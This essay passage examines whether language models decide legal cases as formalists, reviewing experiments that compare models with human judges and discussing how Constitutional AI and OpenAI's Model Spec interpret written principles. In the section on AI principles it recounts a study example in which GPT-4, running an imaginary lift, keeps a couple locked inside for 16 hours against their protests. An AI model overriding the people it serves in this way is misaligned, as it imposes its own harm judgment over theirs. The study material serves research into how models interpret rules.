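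Pruss and Allen also argue that ordinary meaning is not a fact to be discovered. Textualists usually define it as what a reasonable reader would understand, but that reader is imaginary. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried to get around this problem, using the park rule as their example. They asked a GPT model how many people would call a bicycle, an ambulance and other objects "vehicles", and compared its estimates with a survey of 2,800 people. After trying several prompts, they found one that produced estimates fairly close to the survey results. Pruss and Allen reply that Engel and McAdams treated the survey as the right answer and then adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced it.

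This is a fair criticism of the method, but the argument about the imaginary reader proves less than Pruss and Allen suggest. A court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care also applies an imaginary standard, yet what real drivers do is still useful evidence. Surveys could inform a judgment about the reasonable reader in the same way, and so could a model that predicted survey results well.

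Their strongest argument is about the judge's job. Suppose a model could predict exactly how the public would vote on whether a girl broke the park rule by riding her bicycle to the playground. A judge who adopted that vote would be letting a poll decide the case. Tossing a coin would remove the judge's bias just as well, but nobody thinks that is a proper way to judge.

This argument allows some uses of models. Pruss and Allen accept that judges will treat a model's account of "vehicle" as a flawed source of evidence, no more definitive than a dictionary, but they object to asking the model whether the parent with a pushchair broke the rule. Newsom made a similar distinction when he asked models about the phrase "physically restrained" and not about Deleon's case. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because once he had the models' definition, which required bodily contact or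 a device, little remained to decide.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the practice can answer that judges have to use something. David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argue that a model can be useful without being perfectly accurate, provided it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. Those alternatives include dictionaries and corpora, which can leave a judge a lot of freedom, as the Florida mask case shows.

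Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and ordinary people on questions from decided cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of ordinary people on 78 per cent of the questions, and Martínez concluded that it matched their consensus at least as well as the courts had. Purushothama and colleagues got similar numbers from their own data but concluded that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when.

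Martínez has the stronger argument on accuracy. If ordinary readers set the standard, a judge needs to know whether the model does worse than the judge would alone, and an error rate of one fifth does not show that. The comparison is less helpful on manipulation. A lawyer can search dictionaries for a useful definition, but the supply is limited and the other side can check the same books, whereas the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited.

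In 2024 Jonathan Choi thought that language models held "considerable promise" as a source of objective answers. A year later he produced 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes that Hoffman and Arbel had used, and found that models' answers often depended on the wording. Courts could reduce this problem by fixing the model and the wording before a dispute arises, but someone would have to choose them.

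### The law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden address that difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", loosely comparing judgment to energy. Automation can move a value judgment to another person or another stage, but judgment removed from one place "inevitably pops up somewhere else", as Surden (2024) puts it in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*.

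The choice of model can affect whether a rule is read literally or according to its purpose. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether it stops the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house uninvited. One model applied the literal meaning of "soldier" and the other did not, and they reached opposite conclusions. Models that apply an AI developer's written principles can disagree in a similar way. A judge who consulted only one model might never learn that there was a choice between the text and its purpose.

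The prompt is another. Coan and Surden asked the same two models to decide the questions in two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. They varied the instructions about method. On abortion, both models gave these answers:

| Instruction | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? |
|---|---|
| No method specified | Yes |
| Follow a liberal approach that adapts the Constitution to modern conditions | Yes |
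| Follow the original public meaning | No |
| Follow the original public meaning, but treat it as settled only if at least 75 per cent of the public at the time would have recognised it | Yes |

The last two instructions both described originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. The longer one also told the models what to consider when that meaning was unsettled, including precedent and moral reasoning. Choosing between the two descriptions would in effect have decided the case.

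The models also reversed all their answers when given standard counterarguments. This result is weaker evidence because the prompt ended with the instruction to "rewrite your decision", which could easily have led a model to produce a different one. Coan and Surden present the exercise as an illustration, not a rigorous experiment.

The evidence from code supports their thesis. Programmers decided how to count speeding offences, the copyright coders settled many of their terms in a meeting, and someone chose to average people's incomes in Robodebt. In each case, the machine then applied a choice that was not in the legal text.

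The tests on language models support this claim only in part. Choosing which phrase to ask about in Belinda's policy is a legal judgment, but a model's answer can also change because the prompt says "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", which involves no legal judgment. When a model answers "covered" to all 138 disputes, the details of the dispute make no difference to the result. An automated system can therefore remove judgment altogether, instead of moving it to another stage, and produce an arbitrary result.

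Automation can also reduce how much judgment a legal system needs. A legislature that defines an unbroken run of speeding as one offence makes that choice once, so officials do not have to make it for every driver. Schauer and Scalia defend rules partly because they limit the choices left to the person deciding a case, so they could accept much of what Coan and Surden say. Coan and Surden concede that some constitutional disputes have clear answers that nearly everyone accepts, and that models might help decide those disputes or separate them from the hard ones.

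The words of a rule can settle an easy case without fresh judgment, as they do for the driver doing 90, but only because someone has already chosen what the rule counts and how. Those choices are easier to challenge in a conventional program than in a language model. A driver who received 498 tickets could ask to see the program and object to the line that treats each reading as an offence, while an insurer that had to pay Belinda because a language model favoured coverage would have no equivalent line to challenge.

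## Do language models decide cases as formalists?

Researchers test which method a language model follows by changing one feature of a case at a time and checking whether the decision changes. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago and the son of Richard Posner, ran two such experiments with Shivam Saran. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner said, "The AI was a formalist," according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Other researchers have since found similar behaviour, but they do not all use "formalist" in the same sense, and few use it in Huhn's.

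### A war-crimes appeal

The first experiment copied an earlier one on human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether precedent or sympathy does more to change a judge's decision. They gave 32 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. According to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges spent 55 minutes on the case, and the briefs concentrated on one easily understood legal issue.

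The researchers varied whether a precedent supported the trial court's decision or went against it, and whether the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics were sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

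The effect is large, but the experiment was small. Each defendant's appeal went to about 16 judges, so a gap of 45 percentage points is a difference of about seven judges. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal and compared its decisions with those of 31 of these judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Students had shown the same pattern in the experiment.

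Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The summary draws two conclusions that go beyond the experiment. One is that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. A few unsuccessful prompts can't show that, because the model's resistance to prompting could come from its training instead. The other is that judges depart from strict formalism because good judging requires it. But Spamann and Klöhn had chosen characteristics that were legally irrelevant. If two defendants did the same thing and the more likeable one wins more often,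 that looks more like favouritism than good judging. It would be good judging only if the judges were responding to something that ought to matter, such as how much the defendant deserved punishment.

The comparison with students has the same weakness. Posner and Saran point out that most people would not think the students qualified to be judges. But the students could still have been right about this appeal, since experience can also make people careless about the law. Posner and Saran accept that whether GPT-4o was the better or worse judge may depend more on old disputes in legal philosophy than on progress in AI.

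### A car accident between two states

Posner and Saran used a more ordinary dispute for their second experiment. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a road accident. The driver and the injured person lived in one state and the accident happened in another, so the court had to choose which state's law to apply.

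American courts traditionally decided accident cases under the law of the place where the accident happened. Since the 1960s, many have replaced this rule with a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is often the state where both parties live. Klerman and Spamann told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, which uses the old rule, and others that they sat in South Dakota, which uses the standard. They also swapped the roles of Kansas and Nebraska and varied which side was more sympathetic.

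| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The choice affected how much money the injured person could recover, because one state capped damages and the other did not.

The judges' decisions were at best weak evidence that the law mattered, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. Sympathy had no detectable effect. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog *Conflict of Laws*, they added that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to follow the old rule anyway.

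In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this dispute to several language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct outcome under every condition, but some other models made errors. According to secondary accounts, human judges reached the correct outcome 52 per cent of the time.

Since there were only two possible outcomes, 52 per cent is close to what guessing would produce, but it does not show that the judges were guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and would score 50 per cent if the cases were evenly divided. So would a judge who always awarded full compensation. The first is a formalist using the wrong rule, and the second may be a realist who thinks that injured people should recover their losses. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both approaches.

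Posner and Saran followed Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error. They acknowledge that this is less fair when the law is a standard, because a judge who reaches the less obvious result may be using the discretion that the standard allows. Under Wyoming's rule, a judge who applies the law of the wrong state has made a mistake. But the scoring also counts it as an error when a judge under South Dakota's standard applies the law of the place of the accident, even though that judge might have considered the states' interests and found that the place mattered more.

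GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that the model can apply a clear rule to undisputed facts. In the court that applies a standard, the score shows that the model always chose the result a straightforward reading favours. It could have done this by weighing carefully or by treating the standard as another fixed rule. The judges' experiment was also public before GPT-5 came out, so the model may have learned from discussions of the problem.

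In the larger experiment, judges departed from the law without favouring the sympathetic side. This weakens the claim that sympathy sways judges but not language models, which depends mainly on the war-crimes appeal.

### Law against justice

Neither of these experiments offered a good reason to depart from the law. Katz and Zamir ran six experiments that did, using short fictional cases in which following the rule conflicted with what seemed just. They collected about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

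People tended to balance law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules.

This leaves out the weighing of certainty against fairness that a realist like Cardozo would do. Suppose a party has 15 days to appeal and files on day 16 because its lawyer was in hospital. A judge weighing both might accept the appeal but refuse one filed on day 90, since the other side would by then have relied on the case being over. A decision-maker that looks only at the rule refuses both appeals, and one that looks only at the lawyer's misfortune may accept both.

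In Katz and Zamir's experiments, asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. This seems to conflict with *Judge AI*, where precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but the experiments probably used precedent differently. In *Judge AI*'s war-crimes appeal, the precedent bore directly on the one legal issue in dispute. A precedent has less to add when a rule already determines the result, as the rules in Katz and Zamir's cases generally did.

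The models' decisions also varied much less than people's did. Katz and Zamir regard this as generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. One possible drawback is that a rigid model will repeat its mistake in every similar case, whereas when judges disagree, some litigants get a better result and appeal courts have a reason to look again.

Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes related work on contracts in which people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right. The moral judgment is harder to attribute to an instruction to follow the law. These results may not apply to other models, because the study of contract breach found that models from different developers gave very different advice.

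### Thirteen human rights cases

Experiments on sympathy test whether a model ignores things outside the law. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked whether the law itself affects what a model writes. They worried that an AI assistant might introduce political bias into a judge's work, or that lawyers might learn to write submissions that trigger a favourable answer. Career concerns like reputation and promotion also restrain human judges but not a model, though a court can still require a model to justify its answer in terms of legal doctrine.

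The researchers tested this on 13 cases about freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked models to predict each decision and the Court's reasons, and gave them increasing amounts of legal material:

| Condition | What the model received besides the facts |
|---|---|
| No context | Nothing |
| Outline | The Court's four-stage test, with the questions to ask at each stage |
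| Similar passages | Extracts from the Court's own guide that resembled the case |
| Map of the law | The relevant part of a network linking stages, questions and precedents |
| Both | The passages and the map, as separate sections |
| Both, combined | A plan for deciding the case, which a model had built from the passages and the map |

The conditions represent competing theories of judging. Adding doctrine should improve the predictions if it directs attention to the facts that matter, but should not make them much better if it only gives people respectable language for decisions they reach on other grounds.

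Engel and colleagues tested seven models, counting GPT-5 twice because they ran it with both low and high reasoning effort. The best models did well with no context, but retrieving the legal material brought their outcomes and reasons significantly closer to the Court's. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had finished training before the Court decided any of the 13 cases, so neither could have remembered the results. The others might have remembered them, but that would not explain why the extra material helped.

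With only 13 cases, one changed prediction moves a model's accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points. Another language model graded the reasons by comparing them with the Court's, and it may have given credit for phrases taken from the Court's guide. The outcomes are better evidence, since a model cannot predict them correctly by imitating the Court's style.

A model that follows this doctrine is not necessarily a formalist by Huhn's definition, because the Court's approach to freedom of assembly includes proportionality, which requires a judge to weigh the restriction against the reasons for it. To follow the test, a model would have to balance interests at that stage.

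### Formalism in written judgments

If models learn how to judge by reading judgments, it helps to know how formalist those judgments are. Scholars often describe courts in Central and Eastern Europe as unusually formalist and trace this to the communist period. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, checked this claim against 272 decisions from the Czech Republic's two highest ordinary courts.

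Legal experts labelled the arguments in 9,183 paragraphs. They counted four types as formalist: arguments from the wording of the law, its place in the legal system, earlier cases and scholarly commentary. The other four types were arguments from legislative history, principles, purpose and practical consequences. The experts also labelled each decision as a whole, because a single decisive principle can matter more than a dozen passing references to the text.

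Koref and colleagues conclude that their evidence challenges the prevailing view of the region, which had spread largely through anecdotes. The Supreme Court is usually described as a formalist holdover from communism, and the Supreme Administrative Court, founded in 2003 with younger judges, as more open in its reasoning.

These labels describe the reasons judges write, which can differ widely from what the experiments show affects their decisions. The judges in the war-crimes appeal wrote about precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character, so a reader would not have discovered the sympathy effect from their opinions. A fair comparison between models and people therefore has to use the same kind of evidence for both. Those judges would look much more like GPT-4o if compared by their written reasons rather than their decisions.

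### What the studies count as formalism

The studies also divide up legal reasoning differently from Huhn. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes a sentence in which Posner and Saran explain their terms. GPT-4o is more formalist in that it follows precedent, and judges are less so in that sympathy sways them. A careful comparison with Huhn's scheme looks like this:

| What a decision-maker does | What the study calls it | Where it fits in Huhn's scheme |
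|---|---|---|
| Follows precedent in the war-crimes appeal | Formalism | Formalism if the facts match in every relevant respect, analogy if they are only similar |
| Favours the sympathetic defendant | Departure from formalism | None of the three; it supports descriptive realism |
| Picks the expected law for the car accident | Following the law | Formalism in Wyoming; possibly balancing in South Dakota |
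| Departs from a rule to avoid injustice | Justice or equity | Realism, if the decision-maker weighs the interests |
| Cites an earlier case in a Czech judgment | Formalism | Formalism or analogy |
| Cites a law's purpose or its consequences | Non-formalism | Realism |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can decide a case as a formalist would, by finding the governing rule and applying it to agreed facts without being distracted. But the Wyoming case was easy in Hart's sense, because nobody had to decide whether the collision was an "accident". Answers were much less stable in the experiments on insurance policies, where the disputed word was unclear.

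We can learn little about analogy from these results. GPT-4o followed a precedent that supported one outcome, but it did not have to choose between two that supported opposite outcomes, as Thomas and Kennedy did. Someone could test how models make that choice by giving them the facts of *Denver Area* with new names and a new technology, then changing which of the operator's roles resembled the precedent.

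Indifference to sympathy is almost irrelevant to realism, since yielding to sympathy is not policy analysis. Katz and Zamir come closer to testing Huhn's method, and their models did badly at its last step, balancing the interests on each side. But the models could decide by justice when instructed to, so the results do not show that they were unable to recognise those interests.

### Why the models might behave this way

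Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training text, the University of Chicago Law School reports. He argues that they learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasons judges publish, without the motives and pressures behind them. The war-crimes experiment fits this explanation well. If all 32 judges had published their opinions, a model trained on those opinions would have learned that judges discuss precedent and don't mention whether they like the defendant.

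But models' training data also includes novels, newspapers and a century of legal realists arguing that judges' account of how they decide cases is false. Posner's theory doesn't explain on its own why a model follows that account rather than the critics'. The most likely reason is that the experimenters asked it to act as a judge.

Katz and Zamir's results suggest that instructions matter a great deal. The same models followed the law or ignored it depending on what the researchers asked for, which we would not expect if the models were consistently formalist. The prompts in many experiments and commercial systems also specify how to decide. The system message in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), for example, includes the instruction "Decide each request by applying the written criteria to the verified facts". A model that does so is following instructions,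 so its behaviour is little evidence of how it would decide without them.

GPT-4o continued to dismiss sympathy even after Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, so instructions do not fully explain its behavior. Its training to avoid bias may have counteracted the prompt. Treating a defendant better because he is likeable resembles the discrimination that developers try to remove, and a model could reasonably refuse to do so but still consider a law's purpose.

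The prompts meant to loosen the formalism had mixed results. The January 2025 version of *Judge AI* reported "little success", and a later revision reported none. Katz and Zamir tried similar prompts, asking models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do. Both somewhat reduced the formalism, but the models remained far more rigid than people. Katz and Zamir had tens of thousands of decisions, so they may have detected effects that a smaller experiment would miss. Their cases also gave the models better reasons to depart from the rules.

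Asking about an everyday rule instead of a court case may have a bigger effect. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which people judge whether someone has broken such a rule. One rule is against wearing shoes indoors and is meant to keep the floor clean, so a visitor in brand new shoes breaks its wording but not its purpose. People give weight to both, and earlier studies found that language models' answers correlated very highly with theirs. Those models could evidently consider a rule's purpose when they were not asked for a judicial decision.

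Changing the role can also bring back the effects of personal background. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own and more lenient towards those whose backgrounds matched. The models could have been imitating how such jurors are expected to behave. Even so, a court that found that sympathy did not affect a model's decisions as a judge should not assume the same of every other role.

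### Models from 2026

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old. The best evidence on newer models comes from studies that do not repeat the experiments on sympathy. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested models for rigidity in deciding criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote down three judgments: the one the court had given, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds the law did not support. The researchers then checked which of the three was closest to each model's outcome and sentence.

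| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

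Tu and colleagues emphasise that the commercial models' mistakes lean towards rigidity, while those of the three smaller models with downloadable weights lean towards unsupported grounds. This is true, but the mistakes were few. GPT-5.6, the stronger model, gave the rigid result in seven of 128 cases, and Gemma did so in 26. GPT-5.6 was therefore less rigid overall, even though nearly all of its errors were rigid. Gemini's 12 mistakes were split seven to five, too close to show any leaning.

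On this test, the leading models usually took account of the circumstances that had influenced the court, or at least reached the same result. GPT-5.6 matched the recorded sentence exactly in 85 per cent of cases, which is surprisingly high given that judges have wide discretion. The cases came from publicly released recordings, so the model may have recognised some of them even though the researchers had replaced the participants' names.

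Memory is an even bigger problem in tests that use US Supreme Court cases. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models the facts and the main legal question from 110 cases in which the justices had divided. Given only this information, the models gave the majority's answer 91 per cent of the time, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to recall.

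They then gave each model a profile of an unnamed justice, built from that justice's earlier opinions, and asked it to predict how the justice would answer. The profile described 14 tendencies, including whether the justice favoured formalism or attention to consequences, and wording or purpose. With the profile, the models' accuracy rose from 9 to 41 per cent when the justice had dissented, but fell from 91 to 83 per cent when the justice had written for the majority.

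With the profile, the models' overall accuracy rose to 62 per cent. It would have stayed at 50 per cent if the profile had only made them contradict the Court at random. The improvement suggests that newer models can partly adopt a different judicial philosophy described to them, including one that gives less weight to the text. The profile also records political views, but most of the improvement remained without them.

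The models recognised formalism in judicial opinions more reliably than they applied a judge's philosophy. Zheng and colleagues asked them to label 220 opinions. The models agreed with law-trained readers on whether an opinion relied on formalism or consequences about as often as the readers agreed with one another. When asked to decide a case using a dissenting judge's profile, the models still gave the majority's answer more than half the time. Some of those answers may reflect memorised results, and Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by testing models on unfamiliar cases with invented profiles.

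## The same choice in the written rules that govern AI models

A language model that acts as a judge already follows another text, the written principles of behaviour its developer trained it on. Anthropic calls its text for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both rely on ordinary words such as "harm", so they are ambiguous in the way statutes are.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and still kept them shut after 16 hours, during which the couple shouted, cried and tried to force their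 way out. It treated imprisonment as a possible harm too, but ranked the virus as worse. Under a narrower reading of "harm", it would have let them out.

### From a written principle to a trained model

Developers first trained chatbots on the ratings of people who compared pairs of answers. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of this rating by reference to written principles. He and colleagues describe the process:

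1. A model trained to be helpful answers requests that could lead to harm.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of a principle picked at random, and the original model rewrites the answer. They repeat this with other principles.
3. The developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judging model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
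5. Further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

A model interprets the principles in steps 2 and 4. If it counts only physical injury as harm in one comparison but includes hurt feelings in the next, the new model is trained on conflicting definitions of harm.

Claude's constitution is now 20,000 words long. It plays a direct role in training, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

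### A medical question answered in three ways

An earlier principle for Claude, as He and colleagues reword it, forbids specific medical advice in a response but allows general discussion of medicine. A user might describe a spreading rash and ask whether it can wait until Monday.

A model that applies the rule by its terms has to decide whether "see a doctor tonight" is specific medical advice. It probably is, since it tells one person what to do about one rash, so the model would give only general facts about rashes.

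A model with a collection of decided cases would look for the closest one. Perhaps reviewers approved an answer that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and rejected one that chose the dose of a prescription drug. Telling the user to see a doctor is more like the approved answer, so the model may do it.

A model that weighs stated values would compare the danger of delay with the danger of sounding too certain. It would probably also tell the user to see a doctor.

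AI developers face the same trade-off between rules and standards as lawmakers do. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behaviour.

### How often models disagree about a principle

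To measure this ambiguity, He and colleagues reworded 56 of Claude's principles as commands. They then asked five open-weight models whether chatbot responses from real conversations complied. For each response they calculated the entropy of the five verdicts, a measure of disagreement:

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Here p is the share of models that answered "yes" and q the share that answered "no". Entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

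For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the responses. The most disputed principle requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models disagreed about it in 94 per cent of cases, with an average entropy of 0.81. They disagreed about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion in only 21 per cent of cases.

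The rewording probably caused some of this disagreement. Anthropic's original principles were used to choose the better of two responses, whereas the new versions set a requirement for every response. A soup recipe does not recognise a right to equality, and the models may have disagreed about whether it had to, even if they agreed on what equality means. The original method has a related weakness, since a judging model could have to compare two soup recipes under the equality principle, which gives no good reason to prefer either. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a principle applies. Courts seldom face this problem because people rarely sue under a law unrelated to their dispute.

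The models also tended to follow a principle's purpose over its exact wording. He and colleagues told each model to interpret the principles narrowly and then broadly. When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts on a response, the verdict the model had given without either instruction more often matched the broad reading. GPT-4o and GPT-5 seemed to follow the rules much more strictly when they decided court cases. He and colleagues tested different models, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that language models are formalists on every task.

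### Telling the models how to interpret

As a first remedy, the researchers limited how the models could interpret a principle. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal canons and theories of interpretation, and tested them on the five principles on which the models had disagreed most. The table gives the lowest average entropy that any of the 12 produced.

| Principle, shortened | No instruction | Best instruction | What the best instruction required |
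|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat a list as complete |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat a list as complete |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or make the parts compatible (tied) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Make the parts compatible |

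No instruction was best for every principle. Following the purpose greatly reduced disagreement over assumptions about the user but not over human control. A developer who had to choose an instruction in advance would therefore usually do worse than the table suggests.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the five models, hardly changed its verdicts on the equality principle when the instructions changed, and their entropy never rose above 0.03. Yet the five models disagreed more on this principle than on any other. A company that used Qwen as its only judge would see consistent verdicts and might wrongly conclude that the principle was clear.

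### Rewriting the principles

The second remedy was to revise the principles. He and colleagues had Qwen apply each principle under all 12 instructions, as if it were 12 interpreters, and trained a smaller model to rewrite the principle so that the verdicts would agree. They did this for the five principles on which Qwen's verdicts had varied most. Average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

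These reductions are not comparable with those from the first remedy, though they look larger. The first experiment measured disagreement among five models, while the second measured how one model's verdicts varied with its instructions. Other models might still disagree about the revised principles.

Some revisions also changed what the principle required. A response originally had to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but after the revision it only had to "not promote or condone" them. A soup recipe satisfies the new version but arguably violates the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the two thought the revision largely kept the original meaning. Lawyers would probably consider the change more significant, because a duty to rescue a drowning stranger is very different from a duty not to push someone into the water.

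A simpler method, which prompted a model for revisions without training it, made a worse mistake. It turned a principle about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include a song or rhyme promoting good behaviour. Interpreters could easily agree on whether a response contained a song, but the people who wrote the original principle did not want one. He and colleagues accept that interpreting a principle more consistently does not guarantee that it still matches its author's intent.

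### Hart's answer for AI developers

In 2024 Caputo argued that developers could learn from Hart's account of open texture. More definitions would not remove all doubt about a principle such as "be fair", so Caputo wanted developers to clarify it through decided examples, as courts clarify rules.

The proposal would change exercises like one that Anthropic ran in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on principles for a model. When a participant chose a principle, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the participant would mark the ones that matched what they had in mind. Researchers could also look for examples that people agreed on even though they had chosen different principles. This step follows Sunstein's argument that people can agree on a result without sharing a theory.

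Caputo admits that the language model might generate mostly typical examples, while developers most need guidance on doubtful ones at the edge of a word's meaning. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give each example when two conflicted.

### Dworkin, Sunstein and case-based alignment

In a 2026 essay, Caputo also draws on Dworkin, who thought a judge should decide a hard case in two stages. The judge first looks for theories that fit the earlier decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares the first stage to a model's initial training on a huge body of text, and the second to Constitutional AI, which trains the model to follow written principles. Caputo also suggests ranking these principles so that a few high-level ones, such as justice, guide the interpretation of the rest.

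Caputo pairs Sunstein's defence of analogy with case-based alignment, a method from the University of Washington that guides models with decided examples. The researchers collected legal questions, including one about legal strategy for a mobile game company, taken from an online forum. They drafted five kinds of response, ranging from a warning that the question broke the content policy to a specific answer. Legal experts explained which they preferred and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the players were children. A language model then used these factors to write variations of the original questions, and members of the public judged responses to the new versions.

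The details that changed the experts' minds work much like the factors in CATO, the program for arguing from trade secret cases, and people have to supply both. The researchers had not yet used their cases to train a model when Caputo wrote most of the essay in spring 2024. Caputo thinks the most promising approach may be to combine the two methods, using cases to show what a constitution's principles mean.

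### Where the comparison with judges fails

Caputo acknowledges one difference between Dworkin's judge and a model. The judge rejects any theory that does not state a principle of justice, even if it fits the earlier cases. A model in its initial training learns whatever patterns the text contains, including prejudiced ones that developers try to correct afterwards.

Legal systems and Constitutional AI differ more in their institutions than in their reasoning. A court publishes an opinion, which the losing side can appeal and later courts can cite. In Constitutional AI, a judging model makes many small rulings, and their effect is absorbed into the trained model's parameters. According to He and colleagues, there is no equivalent of appeal courts to check interpretations, and no legislative history to show what a principle was meant to do. The same company usually writes the principles, chooses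 the model that interprets them and enforces the result through training, whereas most legal systems divide these jobs.

Training also changes the decision-maker. A judge who thinks a precedent is wrong can still follow it and explain the disagreement in an opinion that later persuades a higher court. When a developer trains a model to favor the preferred answer, the training may leave no trace of a reasonable alternative.

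Developers have one advantage over legislatures because they can test a redrafted rule before it affects anyone. He et al., for example, could test a redrafted principle on 5,000 conversations first.

### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgment for cases their instructions do not cover, but must still respect people's intentions and accept human oversight. Hart made much the same argument about judges' discretion.

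The updated Model Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and that OpenAI still sets firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for conflicting instructions. The new Spec therefore combines methods, because a model should consider what people are trying to achieve and whom its actions will affect, but within fixed rules about safety and authority.

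OpenAI's decision shows what one leading developer thinks capable models need, but it does not show that models behave better under such a text. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods.

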